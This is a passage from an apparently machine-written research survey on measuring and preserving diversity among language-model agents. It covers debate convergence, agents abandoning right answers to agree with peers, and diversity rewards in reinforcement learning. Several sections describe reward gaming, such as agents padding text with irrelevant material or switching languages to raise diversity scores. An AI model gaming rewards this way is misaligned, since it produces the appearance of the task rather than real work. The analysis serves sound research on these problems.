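Another approach is to group equivalent texts and count the groups. For short answers, a classifier can treat two texts as equivalent if it judges that each implies the other. This recognizes the restatement about rubies as the same claim and the contradiction as a different one. But the judgments can be inconsistent. If the classifier matches text A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the number of groups can depend on the order of the comparisons. A classifier that looks only at conclusions would also put every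 correct solution to a mathematics problem in one group.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured approach diversity using the language model GPT-5.2 as a judge. The judge grouped correct solutions by their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem and the viewpoint they took, such as coordinates or pure geometry. It first grouped the solutions within batches of up to eight, then grouped one representative from each of the resulting groups.

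The number of groups grows with the number of solutions, so Lee and colleagues estimated how many approaches would appear among N correct solutions. If the judge divides M correct solutions into groups of size nᵢ, the estimate is

sum over groups of [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

Each term is the chance that at least one of the N solutions comes from that group, as in the formula for pass@k. If ten solutions fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, two picked at random cover 1.51 approaches on average, compared with 1.73 for groups of 4, 3 and 3. The score therefore rewards using several approaches regularly, not just producing a rare one.

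A judge can ignore differences in wording, but its count of approaches depends on its instructions. In early trials, the judge counted solutions as different approaches when they differed only in notation or in an extra checking step, so Lee and colleagues told it to group doubtful cases together. The count also varies with the judge used. For one untrained model, the estimate for 16 solutions was 2.30 approaches with GPT-5.2 and 2.13 with Claude Sonnet 5.

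### Comparing answers and beliefs

The simplest score for answers is the disagreement rate, the share of questions on which two agents give different answers. It requires no answer key, but it counts disagreements caused by random sampling as well as those caused by differences between the agents. If two agents each answer 595 with probability 55% and 560 with probability 45%, they disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time, even though their beliefs are identical.

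The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Lupu and colleagues applied to the trajectories of Hanabi players, avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities themselves:

JSD = H(average of the agents' distributions) − average of H(each agent's distribution)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD of two agents ranges from 0 to 1 bit. In the earlier example of belief diversity, one agent gave 595 a probability of 95% and the other gave it 55%. If both assign the rest to 560, the average distribution is 75% and 25%, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The agents' own entropies average 0.64 bits, so the JSD is 0.17 bits. Both agents consider 595 most likely, so their disagreement rate would be 0 if each always gave its most likely answer.

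Calculating the JSD requires the probability of each agent's possible answers, which researchers can estimate by asking each agent the same question many times. If they sample only once from each agent, the estimated JSD is 1 bit when the answers differ and 0 when they match, so its average over questions equals the disagreement rate. With too few samples, agents with identical beliefs can appear to differ.

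Error correlation is the closest of these measures to what matters for voting, but it requires an answer key. If two agents are wrong on shares w₁ and w₂ of the questions, it is

(share on which both are wrong − w₁w₂) / √(w₁(1 − w₁)w₂(1 − w₂))

For two agents that are each wrong 30% of the time, the correlation between their errors is 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions, 0 if both are wrong on 9% of the questions, and −0.43 if they are never wrong on the same question. The correlation doesn't depend on which wrong answers the agents give, so two agents that are wrong on the same questions have a correlation of 1 even if their wrong answers always differ and could not outvote a right one.

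The result also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose two agents are always right on the easy half of a test and right 40% of the time on the hard half, where their errors are independent. Each is wrong on 30% of all questions and both are wrong on 18%, so the correlation between their errors is (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.43. Removing the easy questions would reduce the correlation to 0 without changing the agents.

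### What moves a score when the agents stay the same

Changing the encoder changes every score based on embeddings. When Patel switched encoders, the average cosine rose from 0.888 to 0.908 and the effective rank fell from 2.17 to 2.09, although the second test used only half as many questions. For three texts with equal cosines, that increase in cosine would lower the determinant by about a third, from 0.035 to 0.024. Su and colleagues found that an encoder designed to represent writing style could not measure diversity of meaning, and that some scores worked better with some meaning encoders than with others. Unrelated texts do not necessarily have a cosine near 0, so 0.888 is hard to interpret without knowing what cosine the same encoder gives them.

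Text length affects some of these measures. Distinct-n tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur. Some methods add up the model's uncertainty about each token, so the total grows with length. At half a bit per token, a 100-token answer has 50 bits and a 400-token answer has 200, even if the extra 300 tokens are padding. To compare Vendi Scores from early and late in a conversation, Kong and colleagues used blocks of text with equal numbers of tokens.

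The choice of which text to compare can reverse a result. Two agents that reach the answer 595 by different methods have identical final answers but different reasoning. If one of them makes a small slip at the end, the answers conflict, though its reasoning has barely changed. Full solutions also share material that has little to do with the method, such as the restated problem and the answer format. Lee and colleagues found that a median of 61.2% of a correct solution's wording also appeared in other correct solutions to the same problem.

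A simplified model shows the effect on a cosine. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared part of length a and a part of length b that is unrelated to anything in the other texts. The cosine between two texts is then

a² / (a² + b²)

The similarity equals 0.888 when the shared part is about 2.8 times as long as the individual part. In this model, agents with completely unrelated methods could therefore score 0.888, although real encoders do not add up the parts of a text so neatly.

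The questions limit how much difference a study can find. Lee and colleagues looked for problems that a model could solve in at least three distinct ways, leaving out those that were too hard or had very short solutions. Only 9 of 1,319 problems qualified in GSM8K, the grade-school collection from which Patel took the questions, compared with 328 of 675 in a collection of olympiad problems. The high similarity of Patel's agents may therefore be partly due to the questions.

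Measured diversity also depends on whether the comparison is within one conversation or across several. Kong and colleagues measured diversity within a conversation as the distance between its current ten rounds and its first ten, and diversity across conversations as the average distance between them at the same stage. If three conversations all move from cooking to astronomy, diversity is high within each conversation but low across them. If each stays on its own separate topic, the reverse is true.

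For these reasons, values from different studies are rarely comparable. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported mean distances of 0.02 to 0.04 between correct answers to competition problems. Patel's agents had a mean distance of 0.112, but this does not show that they were more diverse than the models in that paper.

### Why a useful description can be a bad reward

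A score can predict performance in ordinary systems because the usual causes of variety, such as different models or prompts, change both the score and the reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that teams with a higher K\* were generally more accurate, but they had not trained any of those teams to raise K\*. Training reinforces any change that raises the reward, including changes that were rare or absent when researchers tested the score.

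In the simplified model of embeddings, suppose that each agent adds its own irrelevant material, which doubles the length of its individual part. The cosine between the texts falls from 0.888 to 0.665. The mean distance triples to 0.335, the determinant rises from 0.035 to 0.26, and the Vendi Score rises from 1.37 to 1.99. All three scores improve even though the solutions have not changed. If irrelevant material is easier to learn than a new method, training will tend to produce it.

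Some scores can also reach their maximum when a collection contains duplicates. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proposes that a score should increase when items move further apart, that duplicates should not make a collection look more diverse, and that a small change in the items should not make the score jump. Mean distance fails the condition on duplicates. Four embeddings that point as far apart as possible have a mean cosine distance of 1.33, but so does a set with two identical embeddings and two copies of their opposite. Agents trained on mean distance could therefore get the maximum score by forming two groups of copies. A score that meets all three conditions would prevent this, but it would still reward irrelevant text if the encoder placed that text far from the rest.

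A group's score must also be divided among its members before it can reward them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, do this by leaving out one text at a time. Their diversity score D is the average of −log(1 + mᵢ), where mᵢ is text i's average similarity to the others, and

contribution of text i = D(all texts) − D(all texts except i)

If two texts are identical and a third is unrelated to them, the third contributes about +0.42 and each duplicate about −0.27. When every cosine is 0.888, as in the example, each text contributes 0, as it would if all three were unrelated. The reward therefore encourages each agent to differ from the rest of its group, whether through a new method or an odd digression.

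Scores for answers and beliefs have similar weaknesses. An agent can raise the disagreement rate by giving wrong answers, and it can raise the JSD by exaggerating its confidence. Even error correlation, which takes the correct answers into account, can improve while the team gets worse. Suppose two agents are wrong on the same 30 of 100 questions, so their correlation is 1. If one of them also gets 30 other questions wrong, the correlation falls to 0.53. That agent is now wrong twice as often, and both agents still get the original 30 wrong.

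## 2023 to 2026: language-model agents that converge, and ways to slow it

In a multi-agent debate, language-model agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Du and colleagues tested the method in 2023. They wanted the agents to agree, and debate did better than voting on arithmetic. Later studies found that agents often give up right answers after reading wrong ones, and that discussion narrows the range of ideas when a task has no single right answer. Researchers have tried to slow this convergence without a diversity reward by changing which models take part, what each agent reads, and how the team picks its final answer.

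### What a debate must add to a vote

A debate usually ends in a vote, so it should be compared with a vote on the agents' first answers, before they have read each other's. Exchanging answers does not by itself beat that vote. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, an immediate majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If every agent instead spends each round copying the answer of a randomly chosen team member, possibly itself, right answers spread no faster than wrong ones, and the expected share of right answers stays at 70%. Eventually all three agents give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, so the team loses the 8.4 percentage points it would have gained by voting immediately.

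Choi, Zhu and Li reached a similar conclusion about factual questions in *Debate or Vote* (2026). Under their assumptions, the agents' beliefs do not change on average from one round to the next. A debate can therefore beat the vote only if agents adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones. This tendency is plausible when a good solution is easy to check, as in the treasure-chest problem, but less so when the answer depends on general knowledge.

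### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, made this comparison with three models of different strength: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Ten teams of three agents debated for two rounds. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), with 100 per test and five repetitions. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the teams, by vote before and after the debate.

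| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten teams, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes were about the size of the standard errors, which were mostly one to three points, but some were much larger, such as a 12-point fall on MMLU for a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Debate did best on mathematics, where accuracy rose for six of the ten teams.

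When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This is partly because accurate agents have more right answers to lose. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time, and a debate makes it abandon 10% of its right answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 7.5 percentage points and gains 5, so its accuracy falls to 72.5% even though it is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

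Agents were also most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely when more agents did. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents to maximize their total payoff, which would be 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The instruction did not noticeably reduce the number of abandoned right answers, and in many cases the number rose. Because only the prompt changed, this result doesn't show what training with such a payoff would do.

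Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, extended the term to agents that agree too readily with one another. They looked at questions on which the agents began by disagreeing and at least one was right, and measured

disagreement collapse rate = share of these questions on which the agents do not end up unanimously right

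Two copies of Llama 3.3-70B had a rate of 86% on CommonsenseQA and an accuracy of 83.7%, compared with an accuracy of 85.0% for a single copy. Three copies of Qwen3-32B had a rate of only 32% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and debate raised accuracy from 66.5% to 72.1%. The 66.5% was a single agent's accuracy, so some or all of that gain could have come from voting.

The rate also includes cases that don't involve sycophancy. If one agent keeps its right answer and the other keeps its wrong one, the question counts as a collapse even though neither agent gave in. Rates for teams of two and three are also hard to compare, because when agents disagree, only a team of three can start with a majority for the right answer.

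Yao and colleagues then varied the agents' readiness to agree, using eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony ahead of accuracy. Debates without a judge went worst when every agent was a peacemaker. They went best with a mix of troublemakers and peacemakers, probably because a debate needs both an agent that holds its position and one that can be persuaded.

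### Better texts from a narrower range

On creative tasks, debate can improve each text while making the texts more alike. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, had five copies of a model debate for two rounds, then had another copy pick the best text. They ran each task 15 times and calculated the Vendi Score for sets of five results, so it could range from 1 to 5. The tasks included scientific ideas, argumentative essays and practical problems that called for unusual uses of objects.

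With Gemma-3-12B, debate raised the quality of scientific ideas from 75.3 to 82.5 out of 100, as scored by another language model, but lowered their variety, measured by the Vendi Score, from 2.69 to 2.44. With Qwen3-8B, quality rose from 66.5 to 74.0 and the Vendi Score fell from 2.54 to 2.47. The Vendi Score was lower after debate in all eight combinations of model and task, though several of the differences were tiny. When the judge instead chose among five texts written independently, variety stayed about the same as for single texts, so the loss came from the discussion rather than the judge's choices.

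A loss of variety within each debate does not always reduce variety across debates, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that it must. If five agents copy one another at random until they all have the same text, each debate ends with no variety. But the surviving text is as random as a single agent's first draft, so the texts from separate debates vary as much as separate first drafts. Variety across debates falls only if discussion repeatedly favors the same kinds of text. Rewarding agents for differing within one debate therefore does not guarantee that the next debate will produce anything new.

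Chen and colleagues measured variety across debates in which agents developed research proposals, with 50 debates on each of 20 topics. They conclude that stronger models, which companies have trained more heavily to behave as users want, produce a narrower range of ideas. Their comparison of GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V3 only partly supports this. They report a Vendi Score of 1.66 for interdisciplinary groups of GPT-5.1 experts, 46% below the 3.09 they give for DeepSeek-V3. But they also give 3.09 for DeepSeek-V3 groups without distinct specialties, and elsewhere they give 2.20 for its interdisciplinary experts, which would put GPT-5.1 only about 24% lower. When the agents played first-year doctoral students, GPT-5.1 scored 2.87 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.76, a difference small enough to be chance.

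The roles that agents played had a larger effect. Across all topics combined, groups of agents playing first-year students had a Vendi Score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. A language model rated the experts' proposals higher overall (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88) but rated the students' proposals as easier to carry out (7.95 against 6.42).

Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to authority. In some groups, a leader gave each of two collaborators a direction to explore. In about 61% of these discussions, a collaborator began a turn with a phrase such as "Building on". Fewer than 1% included a turn that began with open disagreement. In a discussion of reinforcement learning, for example, the leader assigned one collaborator the balance between exploring and exploiting, and the other the problem of scaling up. Neither suggested another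 direction, and the final proposal stayed within the leader's framework.

Whether a leader reduces variety depends on how variety is measured. For proposals on the same topic, groups with a leader scored 2.79 and groups of equals 3.39 with word choice less random than usual, and the gap was similar with word choice more random. But across the pooled proposals from all topics, groups with a leader scored higher, at 6.93 against 5.57. Seniority alone did not reduce variety, since in groups without a leader, senior researchers scored slightly higher than junior ones, at 3.02 against 2.89.

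Adding agents made the proposals only slightly more varied. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the average Vendi Score within a topic rose 7%, from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues also divide the score by the number of agents and report a fall from 1.03 to 0.47, which makes the diminishing returns look more precise than they are. The 7% increase is easier to interpret, because the score describes 50 proposals from 50 separate discussions and its maximum doesn't depend on the number of agents in each discussion.

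### Separating a model's own drift from the effect of discussion

Agents might lose their differences even if they never read one another's statements. To measure this, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, compared each group of agents with a matching set of solo agents. They assigned 25 agents occupations and opinions on a contested question, such as whether to increase immigration, with equal numbers on each side. Each agent first wrote a short statement of its view, and the researchers then continued from these statements in two ways. Before writing each new statement, agents in the group version read their own previous statement and those of their neighbors in a network, while agents in the solo version read only their own.

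After each of ten rounds, another model placed every statement on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The variance of these positions is 1 if the agents divide evenly between the two ends and 0 if they all hold the same position. The effect of discussion is then

loss beyond solo = (final variance of the solo agents) − (final variance of the group)

The variance averaged 0.573 at the start and fell to 0.324 for solo agents and 0.075 for groups in which everyone read everyone else. The solo agents thus lost 0.249 without any discussion, half of the groups' loss of 0.498. A study that compared only the start and end of the group discussions would have attributed twice as much of the loss to the agents' interaction as it caused.

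Almost all of the solo agents' loss of variance came between the first and second rounds. Part of this drop may come from a change in the instructions, because only the first round told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. The researchers did not test a version without that change. The change affected solo and group agents alike, however, so it is less of a problem for the finding that groups lost more variance than solo agents, which held in 98 of 108 comparisons.

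Discussion also pushed agents toward one side. In 53 of the 108 groups, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups and fell to 0.60 among the solo agents. Averaging their opinions would have moved these balanced groups toward the middle. Random copying could carry a group to one end, but the experiment was not designed to identify how agents influenced one another. It used small open models on questions without a right answer, so the effect may differ in size with stronger models or on questions whose answers agents can check.

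### Does it matter who reads whom?

Fadel and colleagues used three networks. In a fully connected one, each agent read the other 24. In a "small world", agents formed a ring and each read roughly six others, mostly near neighbors. In the third, the agents formed two blocks, with many links inside each block and few between them.

| Condition | Others each agent read | Final variance | Average loss |
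|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Small world | 6 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two blocks | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 24 | 0.075 | 86% |

Agents that read more of their peers ended with less variety, but the evidence that the network had an effect is weak. The only statistically significant difference was between the fully connected and small-world networks, and it disappeared when the researchers used the agents' self-declared positions. The small-world and two-block networks also gave different results, although their agents had almost the same number of neighbors.

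Chen and colleagues concluded that dense communication speeds up convergence, and they recommended periods of isolation. In one format, each agent first wrote down its ideas without seeing anyone else's, which made early contributions more varied. In another, the agents split into random subgroups in each round, which kept them criticizing ideas for longer.

The early variety from isolated writing did not, however, last through the later discussion, and the final proposals were no more varied than when every agent saw the whole conversation from the start. Among groups of senior researchers, the Vendi Score within a topic averaged 2.67 with isolated writing and 3.13 with the whole conversation visible, and isolated writing scored lower on all 20 topics. For first-year students, the scores were nearly equal (2.20 and 2.24). One agent in the isolated format also did not take part in the two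 rounds after the writing phase, so the formats differed in more than isolation.

The case for isolating agents is stronger when they vote. In Fadel and colleagues' groups, 62% to 69% of the total fall in variance happened by the second round, so they advise collecting judgments before agents read each other's work. They did not test this advice, but Wynn and colleagues' results support it, since votes taken before debate were usually more accurate than votes taken after.

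Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Chen and colleagues. Dhayalkar measured eight small models' credence in a statement, meaning the probability they gave that it was true, before and after a message from another agent. The influence of the message is

weight = (new credence − old credence) / (other agent's credence − old credence)

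The weight is an agent's change in credence divided by the gap between its credence and the other agent's. If an agent at 0.4 reads a message from one at 0.6 and moves to 0.5, the weight is 0.5. If it moves to 0.7, the weight is 1.5, and if it moves away to 0.3, the weight is −0.5. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of updates fell outside the range between the two agents' credences, whereas classical theories of consensus assume that agents average their opinions, which requires a weight between 0 and 1. Some of these moves reflected the model's own drift, since models also changed their credence when they received no message.

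Small drifts in credence add up over repeated exchanges. If the average credence rises by 0.02 per round, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds, however its agents are connected. In real groups of 12 agents, the shape of the network changed a model's final credence in false statements by at most 0.11, while the choice of model changed it by up to 0.82. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B ended at 0.73 on false statements and groups of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.14. Dhayalkar also simulated 10,000 agents, using a formula fitted to the measured exchanges, and found that the network explained almost none of the differences in the final average.

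These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues', because Dhayalkar measured a group's final average belief in one statement, while Chen and colleagues measured how widely ideas vary across separate discussions. A group whose members all have a credence of 0.7 has the same average as one split evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, but only the second group's members still differ. Also, each agent in the large simulation read one random neighbor per round, so agents in denser networks had no more to read. Fadel and colleagues' experiment is closer to a test of Chen and colleagues' claim, but it leaves the effect of the network uncertain.

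In all of these studies, the agents' opinions drift because of the underlying model. This explains how separate debates could reach similar conclusions even if the agents in each one start with different opinions. It also suggests that changing the models may slow convergence more than changing which agents talk to each other.

### Different models or different personas

Personas are the easiest way to make agents differ, but debate can reduce those differences. Nguyen and colleagues gave five copies of a model the viewpoints of different professions. Their texts started out more varied than those of identical agents, but then lost variety about as fast. For Qwen3-8B's scientific ideas, the final Vendi Score was 2.58 with personas and 2.47 without.

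Agents built on different models differ in ways that do not depend on a prompt. Yang and colleagues found that two diverse agents could match or outperform 16 identical ones. Chen and colleagues tested a group of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all playing first-year students. Its average Vendi Score within a topic was 3.40, compared with 2.76 for three copies of DeepSeek-V3, and it scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics. But the researchers did not test groups of only GPT-4o or only Claude, so one of those models alone might have produced just as much variety.

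A smaller test on five topics gave a different pattern. Mixing models raised the score of interdisciplinary experts from 2.20 to 2.94 but left the score of first-year students about the same (2.64, compared with 2.76). Chen and colleagues infer that mixed models mainly help groups that personas have made too deferential. That explanation does not fit the larger test, in which the first-year students gained clearly. The smaller test also compared mixed groups on five topics with single-model groups on all 20.

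Adding a different model to a team can raise or lower its accuracy. In Yao and colleagues' debates, replacing one of three Qwen agents with a Llama agent raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 72.1% to 73.0%. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, replacing one of three Llama agents with a weak Mistral agent lowered the accuracy of the initial vote on MMLU from 61.6% to 51.8%, and debate lowered it further to 43.6%. The Mistral agent gave different answers, but too many of them were wrong. Some researchers also train mixed teams together, which could change how the models respond to one another as well as which answers they give.

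### Changing what agents start with and what they read

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes two changes to debate among agents. The team starts from a deliberately varied selection of answers, which is more likely to include the right one, and agents state their confidence and take one another's into account. Together, the changes beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six question-answering tests.

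The copying example shows why the two changes should be used together. Suppose a model writes ten answers, of which seven are right and three are wrong in different ways. If three answers are drawn at random, on average 70% of them will be right. If three are selected to be different, only one will be right, so an agent that copies at random will pick it a third of the time. If agents instead copy answers in proportion to their stated confidence, and the right answer has twice the confidence of each wrong one, the chance that an agent adopts it in a given round rises from 1/3 to 1/2. This benefit depends on right answers having higher stated confidence, and the same rule spreads mistakes when wrong answers have higher confidence.

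For creative tasks, Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a style of thinking, such as analytical, emotional or analogical, and repeated it in every round. They also showed each agent only the two texts whose embeddings were furthest from its own, instead of all four. Compared with ordinary debate, this raised the Vendi Score by an average of 26% for Qwen3-8B and 23% for Gemma-3-12B.

Another experiment tested whether distance mattered by keeping the thinking styles and changing the rule for choosing the two texts. For scientific ideas, the Vendi Score was 2.75 when agents read the most similar texts, 2.88 when they read random ones and 3.04 when they read the most distant ones. Quality stayed between 72.1 and 72.8. Both the thinking styles and the choice of texts therefore seem to have helped. Human judges found the method's texts more varied than those from ordinary debate on 35 of 40 tasks,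 and most often saw no difference in quality. In the automatic ratings, however, Qwen3-8B's scientific ideas, which had become much more varied, scored 71.5 for quality, compared with 74.0 after ordinary debate.

The method uses embedding distance only to choose what an agent reads. It does not reward agents for being far from the others, so it does not train them to produce irrelevant text. But it could favor an odd text over a useful one, because a text written by an agent that misunderstood the task may also be far from the rest.

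Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of slowing the loss of opinions, and the most effective changed both what agents read and when they could change their minds. The software removed names, merged nearly identical arguments and grouped the rest by side. Each agent then answered twice, with the two sides in opposite orders. Its recorded position changed only if both answers moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. The software also brought back arguments from a side that had almost vanished. If an agent's position had stopped changing, the software showed it a case against its own view.

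This rule doubled the average final variance from 0.113 to 0.226. No group ended in complete consensus, compared with 21 of the 108 ordinary groups. The variance still fell by half in 91 groups, typically about one round later than without the rule. Part of the improvement follows directly from the rule, which blocks any change of mind that depends on the order of the arguments. The researchers did not measure whether the arguments got better. Most of the 13 remedies that Kong and colleagues tested did not reliably increase variety.

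Another of Fadel and colleagues' remedies, which required each agent to begin with an observation from its own occupation, made agents sound more different without making their opinions much more varied. A simple classifier could identify an agent's occupation from its text 74% of the time, up from 18%, but the final variance of opinions rose only to 0.187. The variance did not rise reliably more in the groups whose occupations became easiest to recognize. A nurse and an accountant can describe different concerns and still reach the same conclusion, so a score based on their wording could overstate how independent their opinions are.

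### Variety that the team cannot use

Another approach is to leave the agents' discussions unchanged and try to make better use of the differences that remain. Patel gave more weight in a vote to agents whose reasoning was further from the others', as measured by embeddings. The complete method answered 87 of the 100 grade-school problems correctly, compared with 84 for an ordinary vote, but results varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. The method also let agents share hints, which contributed more than the weighting did.

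The small gain from weighting is not surprising. If two of three agents agree, the third can outvote them only if its weight exceeds their combined weight. If all three disagree, the most distant agent wins, but distance does not indicate whether its reasoning is original or mistaken.

Maryanskyy and colleagues found that a judge can do better than a vote in mixed teams. But a right answer helps only if the judge recognizes it. Suppose adding a different model raises the chance that at least one answer is right from 80% to 90%, but makes the answers harder to compare, so the judge picks a right answer, when there is one, 75% of the time instead of 90%. The team's accuracy then falls from 72% to 67.5%.

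Yao and colleagues found that debates with a judge can waste much of the variety among agents. When two Qwen agents and one Llama agent disagreed on a CommonsenseQA question and at least one of them was right, the judge still chose a wrong answer 59% of the time.

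## 2025 to 2026: adding diversity to the reward of a language model

Prompts, reading rules and voting rules leave the underlying model unchanged. If that model nearly always solves a problem the same way, most copies of it will too. Since 2025, researchers have tried to change this by adding a diversity reward to the reinforcement learning that trains the model. Most of these methods compare several answers that one model writes to the same prompt. They do not train separate agents, and the answers they compare never interact. But the members of a team are often copies of one model, so training that model to give more varied answers should give the team a wider range to search.

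### Why ordinary reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers

GRPO gives every right answer in a group the same advantage, so training reinforces a method more often if the model already uses it more often. Suppose a model uses method A 60% of the time and method B 20% of the time, both always work, and the remaining 20% of its answers are wrong. In a simplified version of the training rule, the average push on a method is its probability times the difference between its reward, 1 for both methods, and the average reward, 0.8. Method A gets a push of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and method B gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After one update of size 1, method A goes from 3 times as likely as method B to about 3.25 times.

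Training can also lose rare methods by chance. A method that the model uses 5% of the time is missing from 66% of groups of eight answers. Training on those groups makes the other right answers more likely, and some of their added probability comes from the rare method. Once every answer in a group is right, all the advantages are zero, so training on that group does not restore the lost methods.

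Less variety can simply mean fewer mistakes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two by splitting a model's entropy, or uncertainty, into three parts:

total entropy = entropy of right versus wrong + p × (entropy among right answers) + (1 − p) × (entropy among wrong answers)

where p is the chance of a right answer. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with six reinforcement-learning methods and sorted the valid solutions by strategy. They then calculated an effective number of strategies, which is 2 if two strategies are equally common and 1.38 if one accounts for 90% of the solutions. Every trained model for which they could report this number had lost some strategies or come to rely more heavily on a few. They ran each method only once per model, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

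A rising score can hide this loss. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 50%, but pass@10 falls from 97% to 50%. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes research in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@k below the untrained model's when k was large.

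Narrowing eventually slows training, because the model learns nothing from a group of near-identical answers with identical rewards. According to *STARE* (2026), sampling words more randomly only delays this. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models can keep improving without losing entropy, so better answers don't require narrowing.

### Darling: multiplying quality by difference

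Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called Darling. A trained classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing, and each answer's reward is

reward = quality × (share of the other answers in the group that differ from it)

If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on the word "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes have a diversity of 1.

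In mathematics, quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose three of four answers are right and two of those three share an approach. If Darling multiplies quality by the unchanged diversity scores, the rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 0. Darling subtracts the group's mean reward but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The two similar answers therefore each get an advantage of about +0.08, and the distinct one gets about +0.42, five times as much.

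Training can even make right answers less likely. If all four answers are right and three share an approach, the rewards are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 1/2. The three similar answers fall below the mean, so their advantages are negative. This preserves variety, but it could also make the model use its most reliable method less often.

For open-ended requests, Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts, using a reward model (a network that predicts how good people would find an answer) to score quality. On a benchmark of requests with many possible answers, the smaller model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 after Darling. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model at first suggested Amazon every time. After Darling, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

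Darling's answers also won 55.2% of quality comparisons on one test, against 48.7% for GRPO's. But GRPO reached 52.6% when the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation, so more than half of the gain in quality did not come from the diversity reward. The same change barely affected the variety of GRPO's answers (2.28 distinct answers), so the gain in variety did come from the diversity reward.

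On four mathematics competitions, Darling raised the average pass@1 of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 23.4% with GRPO to 26.9%, and its pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, pass@1 rose by 1.9 points and pass@128 by 10.2. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a reward for four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, pass@1 was slightly lower than with GRPO. The model had learned to switch languages or to add remarks about how hard the problem was.

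### DQO: rewarding the volume that answers span

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, based their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), on the determinant of the similarity matrix. To keep the determinant's logarithm finite, they add the full identity matrix I to the similarity matrix K, instead of a tiny multiple of it. Each answer's reward is then

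rᵢ + α × log [det(K + I) / det(K₋ᵢ + I)]

where rᵢ is the quality of answer i, α is the weight of the bonus, and K₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix without that answer. In a group of three answers, the bonus at α = 1 is 0.69 for each if they are unrelated, 0.37 if every cosine similarity is 0.888, and 0.29 if they are identical. Adding I therefore keeps the bonus within narrow limits.

Chen and colleagues showed why the choice of score matters in a small experiment, training a model to recommend a city to visit and then asking it 100 times. After ordinary GRPO, it recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. After training with average pairwise distance, it recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times, the two-cluster pattern that average distance fails to discourage. After training with the determinant, it recommended 11 different cities, though it still chose Budapest 45 times.

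The larger tests used small models. On grade-school mathematics, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters had a similar pass@1 with GRPO (76.8%) and DQO (76.3%), but its pass@10 was higher with DQO (91.2%) than with GRPO (87.9%). A simpler method that rewards uncertainty about each word did slightly better than DQO on the same test, with a pass@1 of 77.0% and a pass@10 of 92.6%. However, that method lowered quality on general instructions, while DQO raised it a little.

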